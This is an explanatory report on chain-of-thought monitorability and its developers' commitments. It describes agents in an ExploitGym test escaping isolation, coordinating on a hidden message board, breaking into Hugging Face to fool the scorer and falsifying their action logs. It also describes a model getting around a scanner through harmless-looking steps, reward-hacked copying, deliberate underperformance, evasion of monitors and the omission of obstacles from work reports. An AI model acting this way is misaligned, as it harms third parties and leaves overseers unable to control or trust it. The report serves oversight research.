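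The result matters even though OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a version of Astra with its reasoning turned off, because Astra sometimes writes an empty CoT when it is free to write a long one. It is harder to say what half an hour of competition mathematics implies for misbehaviour, because planning a data theft takes different skills from solving an equation, and much of the work involves tool calls that a monitor can see. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

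AISI also read Astra's CoTs and could generally follow them, but the style was more compressed than in the two previous models and more phrases had no clear meaning. AISI expects some of these phrases would make sense to a reader with the right context. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read later in long tasks. Outside monitors depend on the summaries that OpenAI provides in place of the full CoT, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in AISI's long cybersecurity simulations.

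### Possible causes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examined the effects of pre-training, architecture, RL and training data written by other models. It used two proxies for monitorability, controllability and what a model can do without a chain of thought (CoT), rather than studying monitorability directly. The researchers found that better pre-training and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a CoT, while RL and model-written data can increase controllability. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their CoTs as developers scale towards more intelligent systems.

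**Greater capability.** The researchers measured the quality of pre-training by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. At one in six, its perplexity would be 6.

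In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity is strongly correlated with better silent reasoning. One possible reason is that people often write down a result without the working, as in "the £40 shirt was 15% off, so I paid £34". To predict "34" with confidence, a model has to do the sum in its layers before it writes the number. If lower perplexity causes the improvement in silent reasoning, monitorability falls as a side effect of what pre-training is meant to achieve, and a developer couldn't simply remove the cause. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and often have more layers, so some of the improvement could come from depth.

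Capability is a weaker explanation for controllability. GPT-5.4 Thinking was more capable than GPT-5.2 Thinking but had hardly any more control over its CoT. Either something else changed between GPT-5.4 and Astra, or control appears only above some level of capability.

OpenAI's task results show that short CoTs account for most of the loss, but they don't establish why Astra writes less. It could need less text, training could have penalized long text, or it could have become less likely to explain its reasoning. If Astra needs less text, asking for more would recover a lot of monitorability only if the extra text contained real reasoning. Astra's better scores with long CoTs give some reason to expect that asking for more text would help, though Astra may write at length mainly when it needs to.

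In March, RL had reduced controllability in OLMo. In Astra, OpenAI found that controllability rose over the course of RL, which it had not seen in previous models. Length may explain part of the difference, because RL often teaches small models to reason for longer, which makes a CoT harder to control, whereas Astra's CoTs are short. But Astra also had far more control than Sol at the same length, so length can't be the full explanation. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no grader put significant direct pressure on Astra's CoT, so an accident like those in earlier models is an unlikely cause.

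Spillover, in which rewards for the final output also change the CoT, is harder to rule out. The questions about a patient's opinion give some evidence against its simplest version, in which training taught Astra to leave such influences out of its answers and the habit spread to its CoTs. That should have made both less open, but the answers mentioned the opinion more often.

Training on text written by other models might make a model's CoT more controllable. Models follow style instructions quite well in their final outputs, so a model trained on a large amount of this text could learn to format its CoT on request too. METR's fine-tuning experiment fits this idea, though METR trained for control deliberately and got a much smaller increase than the one from Sol to Astra.

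Public discussion of monitoring is another possible cause of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* includes a model whose CoT became less monitorable after fine-tuning on synthetic documents, so training text can have this effect. That experiment doesn't show that ordinary web pages about CoT monitoring had the same effect on Astra. A developer could test this by training one smaller model on all the data and another with those pages removed, then comparing how monitorable their CoT is.

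**Recurrent depth.** OpenAI said in September that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not account for the increase in controllability. The rise in controllability from GPT-5.5 to Sol also suggests that loops are not needed for it, if Sol has an ordinary design. OpenAI's statement does not cover what Astra can do without a CoT, and the November study found that some architectural changes improve that ability. The jump in AISI's time horizon came with Astra itself, so loops could have contributed to it if Astra has them. draganover thinks that looping can add to the effect of better pre-training.

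On this evidence, better pre-training looks like the most important cause of Astra's silent reasoning, and architecture added an unknown amount. RL and model-written data are better explanations for Astra's control over its CoT. Silent reasoning and CoT control may also reinforce each other, since a model that does not need its CoT is free to write anything in it. OpenAI found that the two were correlated in Astra.

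Neither proxy is enough to determine how much real monitoring has worsened. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors. If so, the fall in the monitor's scores is stronger evidence of a loss than the rise in controllability, even though the rise is more striking.

### Which figures can be compared

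OpenAI used different versions of its monitorability tests for GPT-5 and Astra, so a difference between their scores could come from the tests as well as the models. It tested GPT-5 in December 2025 with the first version. In April 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new way of filtering out noisy cases, which OpenAI then used for Astra. The Astra tests also included new tasks and a monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that did not exist when OpenAI tested GPT-5.

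| Figures | Comparable? |
|---|---|
| Controllability of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra (1.7%, 16.1%, 60.9%) | Yes: same test, similar lengths |
| Time horizons of Sol and Astra without a CoT (3.6 and 30.9 minutes) | Yes, apart from possible contamination |
| Monitor scores for Sol and Astra in September 2026 | Yes, but some tasks had few cases |
| Monitor scores for GPT-5 in 2025 and Astra in 2026 | Not directly: different tasks, filtering and monitor |
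| GPT-5.4's 0.3% and GPT-5.5's 1.7% | No: GPT-5.4's figure is for much longer CoTs |
| OpenAI's 60.9% and AISI's 93% for Astra | No: different tests |

Comparisons between companies are weaker still. CoT-Control's 13 models included three from Anthropic and none from Google's Gemini family, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. The Decoder reports a score of 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than twice OpenAI's stated maximum of 15.4%. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI no longer counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a year old by then, as a current frontier model. Several stronger models scored far lower, which is another reason to doubt that control simply follows capability.

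A commenter on *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* suggests that Claude's scores may be higher because Anthropic's models do not distinguish strongly between reasoning and answering. If so, they would follow instructions about the CoT for the same reason they follow instructions about an answer. This would make Claude's CoTs easier to control without any increase in silent reasoning, so a high score need not mean the same thing for Claude as for Astra.

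Anthropic's SHADE-Arena result for Claude Mythos Preview cannot fill the gap either, because it is a rate of undetected success, not a G-mean² score. draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without a CoT, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic has also published perplexity scores, but figures from different companies are directly comparable only if the companies use the same text and correct for differences in how their models tokenize it.

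The decline appears to have continued at OpenAI. In the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, published on 17 November 2026, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that monitors that saw both the CoT and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects CoT monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most. A result from "some tests" is too weak to support that forecast, but it is in the direction that OpenAI's November study predicted.

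GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes a good score on these tests less reassuring. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their work reports. An engineer could catch such an omission by reading the invented coding agent's CoT, but if the agent wrote less in its CoT and also reported less at the end, the engineer would have little besides the action log.

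## Diagnosing failures with chains of thought and with other records

An action log may be enough to show that an agent did something wrong, but an engineer also has to find out why. Two failures at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that a chain of thought (CoT) can help a lot with this, though it helps little when nobody is reading it.

### Internal use of a long-running model

OpenAI had monitored chains of thought for some time before July 2026. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, this monitoring focused on the coding agents its own staff used, including agents in long sessions.

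OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. In one incident, the model got around a scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was taking these steps to get around the scanner.

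An agent's purpose is hard to see from single actions. In an invented example, an agent is forbidden to send customer records outside the company. It copies the records to a working folder, gives a testing service access to the folder, and asks the service to publish its test files. A system that approves one action at a time could allow all three. A monitor that reads the whole sequence might detect where the records were going, but this would be much easier if the agent had written down its plan.

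OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. OpenAI reports that when the model improved on the tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in actual use. Checking behavior in actual use is the fourth step of the correction loop, which tests whether the repair worked, and it provides better evidence than good test scores alone.

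In the scanner incident, the model's comments to the user would have revealed its purpose even without the CoT. A developer can't rely on such comments, since AISI found that models often don't admit to cheating when asked.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

OpenAI published its post about the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. In each task, an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string called a flag.

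OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in an internal service for installing software. Roughly 700 then took part in the attack, using credentials they found online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

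The CoTs suggest that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Someone who saw only the actions would probably guess that the agents were stealing answers, because the site hosts test data.

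The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent got its flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals, and listed every motive each agent gave:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
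| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or other attempts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on solutions, and calls attempts to look them up online a primary driver of the incident. The difference affects the repair, because keeping solutions off the internet would remove one reason to attack, but not the agents' interest in the scorer.

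Both accounts blame impossible tasks as well, and for this the other records were more useful than the CoTs. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. If that percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. An engineer could find this pattern from the scores and messages without reading any private reasoning.

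The CoTs were more useful for ruling out the innocent explanation that the agents thought the attack was allowed. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others described the attack as out of scope but carried on because their task was impossible and their peers were doing it. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering.

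Clearer instructions could still help. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's agents broke into out-of-scope systems less than a hundredth as often when given the instructions and surrounding software from its public coding product. An agent can know about a limit without giving it much weight, and the instructions may have led the agents to give it more.

The investigators also searched for agents that had considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which did so. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. This suggests giving agents a way to report a problem or an impossible task without being penalized, a repair the investigators would not have inferred from the log.

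Reading the messages and CoTs together showed how agents influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after writing in its CoT, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The messages alone would show this command but not the first agent's earlier doubt.

### Falsified actions and untouched reasoning

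In this incident, the agents tried to falsify the action log but left the CoT alone, even though engineers usually treat the log as reliable evidence and the CoT as the model's own account. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls whose recorded command or output was false. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, though they could have missed subtler ones.

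The CoTs also showed that the agents tampered to convince the automated scorer that they had obtained their flags properly. The agents very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, and they seemed to assume that the scorer would look only at their actions. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, the policy left investigators with one record that the agents had little reason to falsify.

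The lack of written plans to deceive people is weaker evidence than the written plans to deceive the scorer. An agent that wanted to fool its overseers would have a reason not to write that down, and the AI models that searched the transcripts could have missed any such plan it did write.

OpenAI also used CoTs from millions of past attempts to look for the origins of the behaviour in training. In one attempt, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. In its CoT, it wrote, "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The attempt earned a high reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

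In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. These trends are consistent with the July attack, but they don't prove that particular rewards caused it. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover this part of the diagnosis, so outsiders have not checked it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

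### Why Hugging Face noticed first

The agents had been writing about their plans for two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed wrote in its CoT, "Could communicate by uploading note". OpenAI could have read this at the time, but its CoT monitoring focused on coding by its own staff, and this was a training run.

People at OpenAI saw some of the signs. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the software service offline. OpenAI's repair also wiped the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders who handled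 the outage did not realise how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July, another security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies therefore used ordinary security records to link the activity to the breach, and investigators later used the CoTs to understand why it had happened.

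OpenAI has since extended CoT monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also watching more closely which tools the agents use and what they do. Staff now receive the most serious alerts at any hour, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

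OpenAI says that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so the incident is no longer an independent test of them. The claim also doesn't include the system's false alarm rate. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. In a hypothetical test of 30,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give staff 30 false alarms. Staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, and in June they had decided against stopping a run even after they identified what it was doing.

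### The work of reading so much text

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 3.9 billion tokens. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 108 years to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding label, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, defended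 the behaviour partly on the grounds that the other agents on the message board had approved it.

This resembles AISI's later test, in which a monitor missed more violations after it read the CoT. Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no sign of this. A developer could reduce both problems by using a reader from another model family and having people check a random sample of its work. Someone still has to decide what the readers should look for, and the answer to an open question like "why did these agents join?" is harder to check than a count of forbidden actions.

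### What other records could show

OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought were less informative, and that the model could deliberately do badly on a test without monitors noticing. It then called for ways to audit a model's alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Such methods would be most valuable for failures like deliberately doing badly on a test, where the actions look innocent and the model may write nothing incriminating.

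Action logs are the easiest substitute for CoTs, because developers already keep them. A monitor that saw only the actions even did better on Astra than on Sol. But a log seldom contains the reason for an action. Messages between agents give some of these reasons, though agents don't tell one another everything. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote in its CoT that it was considering keeping a method off the message board until it had used the method itself. Someone reading only the message board would not have seen this.

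A probe looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers. In the simplest kind, h is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer for one token, and the probe calculates

score = σ(w · h + b).

Researchers collect examples with and without the behaviour they want to detect, and adjust w and b until the two groups get different scores. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Probes take little compute to run and don't require the model to write anything down.

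A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. A probe for deception might have reacted to the Hugging Face agents, but it could not have shown that they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Nobody knew about that mistake in advance, so nobody could have collected examples of it to train a probe on. False alarms can also make probes hard to act on. A probe that wrongly reacts to one token in 100,000 will raise about 30 false alarms in a transcript of three million tokens, and an engineer with no CoT to consult may struggle to tell them from real ones.

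Other methods turn the internal numbers into words. One multiplies h by the table the model uses to choose its next token, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An engineer might see that "test" and "skip" scored highly and suspect a shortcut, but those two words alone wouldn't explain the failure. Another method trains a second network to describe the numbers in sentences. This could in principle reveal a mistaken belief, such as the agents' belief about the scorer, but the second network could also produce a fluent description that is wrong.

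Gurnee and colleagues' July 2026 work on what they call the J-space concerns internal representations that a model could put into words. A monitor that read these might recover thoughts that the model left out of its CoT. It would still miss reasoning with no verbal form, such as reasoning that uses the alien concepts Mallen expects.

Researchers can test a translation by changing the internal numbers it refers to and seeing whether the model behaves differently. Li and colleagues did something similar in their study of security flaws, but the effect was modest, and they already knew which idea they were looking for.

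| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Results so far | Use on looped models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent did | Usually the reason; agents may falsify it | About 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts had false entries | Works in the same way |
| Messages between agents | Requests, orders and shared discoveries | Reasons that agents kept to themselves | Showed that 93% of the tasks under discussion were ones no model had solved | Works in the same way |
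| Probe | Whether a known pattern is present | Anything its makers did not train it to find | Li and colleagues' probes scored 0.84 to 0.98, but a classifier that saw only the words did about as well | Fatima's worked perfectly on a tiny recurrent model, perhaps because the input leaked the answer |
| Internal numbers turned into words | Possible content of unwritten steps | Ideas without words; whether the translation is right | One method recovered some intermediate calculations in mathematics | Possible after each loop, if the model trained with varying numbers of loops |

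The last two rows provide much weaker evidence about looped models than a developer would need. Fatima's model was tiny, and the backdoored model that Ramjee probed reasoned in vectors, a different design from looped models. When Wang and colleagues tested Ouro with more loops, their monitor read only text. The newsletter Understanding AI concludes that research on models' internals has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising models.

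These methods also have a practical disadvantage after an incident. An investigator can read a stored CoT at any time, but internal numbers take up far more space. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and 1,152 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes a number, that comes to

26 × 1,152 × 2 ≈ 60,000 bytes per token,

or about 180 gigabytes for a transcript of three million tokens. Extra loops would add to this. A developer would therefore probably discard most of the numbers and run the model on the transcript again if it needed them. After the July attack, OpenAI encrypted the research model and said that even its own researchers could not use it. Wijk and colleagues could still read what the model had written, but they could not have tried a new probe on it.

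### Who can read the raw reasoning

Developers can usually read the full CoT, while users often get only a summary. Suppose the hypothetical coding agent's customer sees the four special cases and a summary that reads "Updated the function so that all tests pass." The customer can tell that the repair is bad but not whether the agent was cheating, had contradictory instructions or lacked a library. The customer could have fixed two of those causes. Summaries can also be missing, as AISI found with Astra.

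People harmed by an agent may have even less evidence to work with. Hugging Face's own records showed that somebody had broken in, and it could shut the intruders out. But it had no access to the reasoning that would have shown they were AI agents looking for clues about a test.

Wijk and colleagues had much better access than most outsiders, but they could publish only some of what they read. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property, so the researchers had to paraphrase others. They marked some paraphrases as uncertain because they weren't sure what the agent had meant. Readers can't check these interpretations against the original wording.

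OpenAI's technical report directly quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, as *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem* complains, though the accompanying blog post includes short extracts. The worry that competitors will train on raw reasoning is a weaker reason to withhold a few hundred sentences explaining a serious incident than to withhold raw reasoning in general.

Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to explain the records to them. Wijk and colleagues questioned nine OpenAI researchers to understand the incident and how OpenAI had put the data together. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Korbak, around the start of October. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not fire them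 for raising safety concerns. Their former colleagues can't easily tell which account is right, and some may now be more cautious about what they tell outside investigators.

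## Developers' promises to keep reasoning readable

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked the companies that build the most capable models to develop standard tests of chain of thought (CoT) monitorability, publish the results in their system cards, and consider the results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A company would not have to publish the results if the tests turned out to have no safety value for its particular uses, and in training and deployment decisions it could weigh monitorability against everything else it cares about.

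The paper's authors include senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they were speaking only for themselves, according to a note on its first page. The paper is therefore not a promise by those companies.

In one of the paper's examples, a developer might consider whether to proceed with a new architecture that has no monitorable CoT, then document the decision in the system card "if the model is deployed". That condition leaves out models that a company only uses internally. This is a large gap, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model.

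The companies came closer to a joint position in January 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum recommends four norms:

- develop monitorability tests, and report the results "as appropriate"
- all else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to "look nice"
- all else equal, prefer architectures that need a CoT for long reasoning, until interpretability offers similar insight
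- treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures

The third norm applies when all else is equal, which is seldom the case. A company usually considers a new architecture because it makes models cheaper or more capable, and it is then unclear what the norm requires. The fourth norm goes a little further, since the Forum's example is a company that turns down a slight gain in capability because it would make the CoT much harder to read. But the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations, and it sets no threshold for any of the norms. Even if OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra has loops, nobody could show from the brief that the company had broken a norm.

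The Forum also decided against recommending that companies publish their models' internal CoTs, because public attention might push developers to tidy them up. Korbak and colleagues had the same worry and made no recommendation either way. The worry is reasonable, but if companies don't publish the CoTs, the public has to rely on others to read them.

### What the companies have said for themselves

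OpenAI's most specific promise, in its September 2026 guidelines, is to bar automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning during training. It is much vaguer about how much monitorability it would give up. The Astra system card mentions "a limit" but doesn't define it. Pachocki warned about a race to build unmonitorable models but did not name a design that OpenAI would refuse to build.

Anthropic says it tries not to train directly against its main monitors. Its newest relevant commitment, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is about what it shares with outside evaluators. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying that it would "generally seek" to share information about architectures when this is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, but that such information "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks".

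In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind describes monitoring the model as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still found the CoT legible and informative. It says it may give outsiders raw CoTs if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Two of its researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, propose a much stricter rule that before moving away from written reasoning, a developer should have to show that monitorability has not suffered. They also suggest commitments, or possibly regulation, to preserve transparent architectures. Google DeepMind has not adopted their proposal as policy in the report that Davies and Bearman describe.

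In the main text of their audit, Davies and Bearman quote no pledge by any of the three companies to keep latent reasoning out of its models. They did not audit Meta, xAI or DeepSeek, so we cannot infer from their findings what those companies have promised.

| Who, and where | What they said | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 brief | Prefer architectures that need a CoT, all else equal | No, because there is no threshold |
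| OpenAI, Astra system card | Monitoring may get worse only up to "a limit" | No, because OpenAI has not defined the limit |
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | Automated graders must not see the CoT | Only with access to training records |
| Anthropic, October 2026 post | Generally seek to share highly relevant facts about architecture | An evaluator would know if Anthropic refused; the public might not |
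| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon report | May give outsiders raw CoTs | Hardly, because "may" leaves it free to refuse |

The promise about graders is the clearest of these, but the public would struggle to verify it. Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally graded chains of thought, and outsiders learned this from the companies themselves. The Apollo Research team that is studying training incentives at OpenAI may be able to check part of this promise.

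### What developers report under the EU code

In Europe, some of this reporting goes to a fixed recipient. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) in July of that year to help developers comply with the EU AI Act's rules for these models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, chaired one of the working groups behind the code's Safety and Security chapter.

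A company that signs up to the chapter must keep the most serious risks from its models at an acceptable level and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among the safety measures a company can use to control these risks, along with filtering the training data and releasing a model in stages. On this reading, a company could comply without keeping its models' reasoning readable, as long as it controlled the risks another way.

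TNW reports that the Model Report is due by the time a model reaches the market and must cover the company's evaluations, its safety measures and any reports from outside evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can judge the results. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

Five samples would reveal a common problem more often than a rare one. Suppose that a model's CoT hides something important in 10% of attempts, and that a reader would recognise this. The chance of finding at least one case among five samples is

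1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If the CoT hides something in only 1% of attempts, the chance that five samples include at least one such attempt falls to about 5%. Twenty evaluations with the same problem would supply 100 samples and raise the chance to 63%. These figures assume that the samples include the CoT. If a company counts only the final answer as the output, the AI Office would receive nothing it could use to judge the reasoning. TNW similarly notes, about models like Astra, that only inputs and outputs remain once a model stops reasoning in text.

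The code has one advantage over a system card. A company can tell a regulator things it wouldn't publish, so its filing could include facts about architecture without revealing them to competitors.

### Five indicators

Davies and Bearman want every developer to report the same five kinds of information, one for each condition that CoT monitoring depends on. They started with 21 candidates, scored each from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as how informative it was and whether an outsider could verify it, and then chose the best for each condition. An earlier version of their paper appeared in July 2026, before Astra.

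| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would report |
|---|---|---|
| The CoT exists and is necessary | Access and architecture | Raw CoTs and relevant facts about the design, for qualified outsiders |
| It is readable | Naturalness | Average legibility from 0 to 4, by type of task |
| It is faithful | Faithfulness | Scores on several tests, before and after the later stages of training |
| The monitor catches harm | Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor |
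| The CoT adds something | Uplift | Monitoring results with actions alone, the CoT alone, and both |

Architecture scored lower than access to the CoT, but Davies and Bearman included it because a looped model can write a normal CoT while doing more of its reasoning outside it. Outsiders who saw only the CoT might then feel safer than they should. The scores are rough, since one author assigned them, the other reviewed them, and only the ends of the scale were defined.

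The audit found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report uplift in full and the other four indicators in part. A partial report typically covers a single domain or method, appears in a research paper rather than a system card, or gives summaries instead of raw data. This record is better than one might expect, given that no developer had included the measure in a model release before March 2026. The companies have largely published results as the 2025 position paper recommended, but they have disclosed much less about how those results affect their decisions.

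Readers still can't compare the companies, because each uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman consider this a serious weakness, but they chose not to prescribe particular tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game and partly to let developers adopt better methods as they appeared. As a result, a developer whose monitor missed 5% of harmful behaviour one year and 15% the next could switch to an easier test and report 5% again. Requiring a company that changes its test to run both versions on at least one model would help, and OpenAI's change of tests between GPT-5 and Astra shows that this is worth doing.

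Most of the indicators measure how monitorable a model is and give little information about why. Davies and Bearman think this is sensible, because outsiders often can't verify how much pressure training put on a CoT, and companies guard that information closely. But it means the indicators would give only indirect evidence of whether a promise about training was working. If legibility fell after a company promised to keep graders away from the CoT, the company might have broken its promise, or kept it and lost legibility through ordinary drift.

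### Publishing depth and keeping the design secret

If companies published opaque serial depth, as Redwood Research proposes, they could make a more precise promise. A company can calculate this figure before training begins, so it would know in advance whether a planned model would break the promise. Redwood also proposes that companies share evidence about monitorability roughly every six months and let outside experts run their own experiments. In the stress tests it suggests, experimenters first ask a model to complete a secret side task without the monitor noticing, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. A company that reported only the results of the first step would probably make its model look more monitorable than it is.

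Companies' main objection to such proposals is that architecture is a trade secret. How much a depth figure would give away depends on what else competitors know. Take an invented model with 100 layers, 16,384 numbers per token and room for about a million tokens of text. Redwood Research's approximate formula puts its depth at 9,300. A model that runs 50 such layers twice would have the same depth. Redwood suggests reporting the figure as a multiple of an open model's depth, and compared with Gemma 3 1B, both models would come out at

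9,300 / 1,954 ≈ 4.8.

A competitor who read "4.8" would not learn how many layers the model had or whether it used loops, but would learn more from a change in the figure. If the company's next model came out at 9.6, competitors would suspect that it had found a worthwhile use for extra depth. A jump to several thousand would make it all but certain that the company had adopted latent reasoning. The figure therefore reveals the most to competitors when the public has the most reason to want it.

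A company could reveal less by declaring only that all its models fall below some maximum depth. No open model that Redwood examined went above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Declaring that every model was below 35,000 would reveal almost nothing competitors didn't already assume, and would rule out long stretches of reasoning in vectors. It would not have settled the argument about Astra, because the hypothetical model above could double its depth and remain well under the limit.

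Redwood concedes that its proposal would involve sharing some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies this. It suggests interviewing staff to verify the figures. This would answer much of the objection, though it depends on employees feeling free to talk.

Developers can also defend secrecy on safety grounds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap"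 for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

The same could be true of a design that makes hidden reasoning easy. But McCandlish's argument applies to instructions, and a depth figure contains no instructions. The general idea of looping is also public. Withholding the figure has risks too. Pachocki feared that confused reporting about Astra would start a race, and a verified figure would have made confusion less likely.

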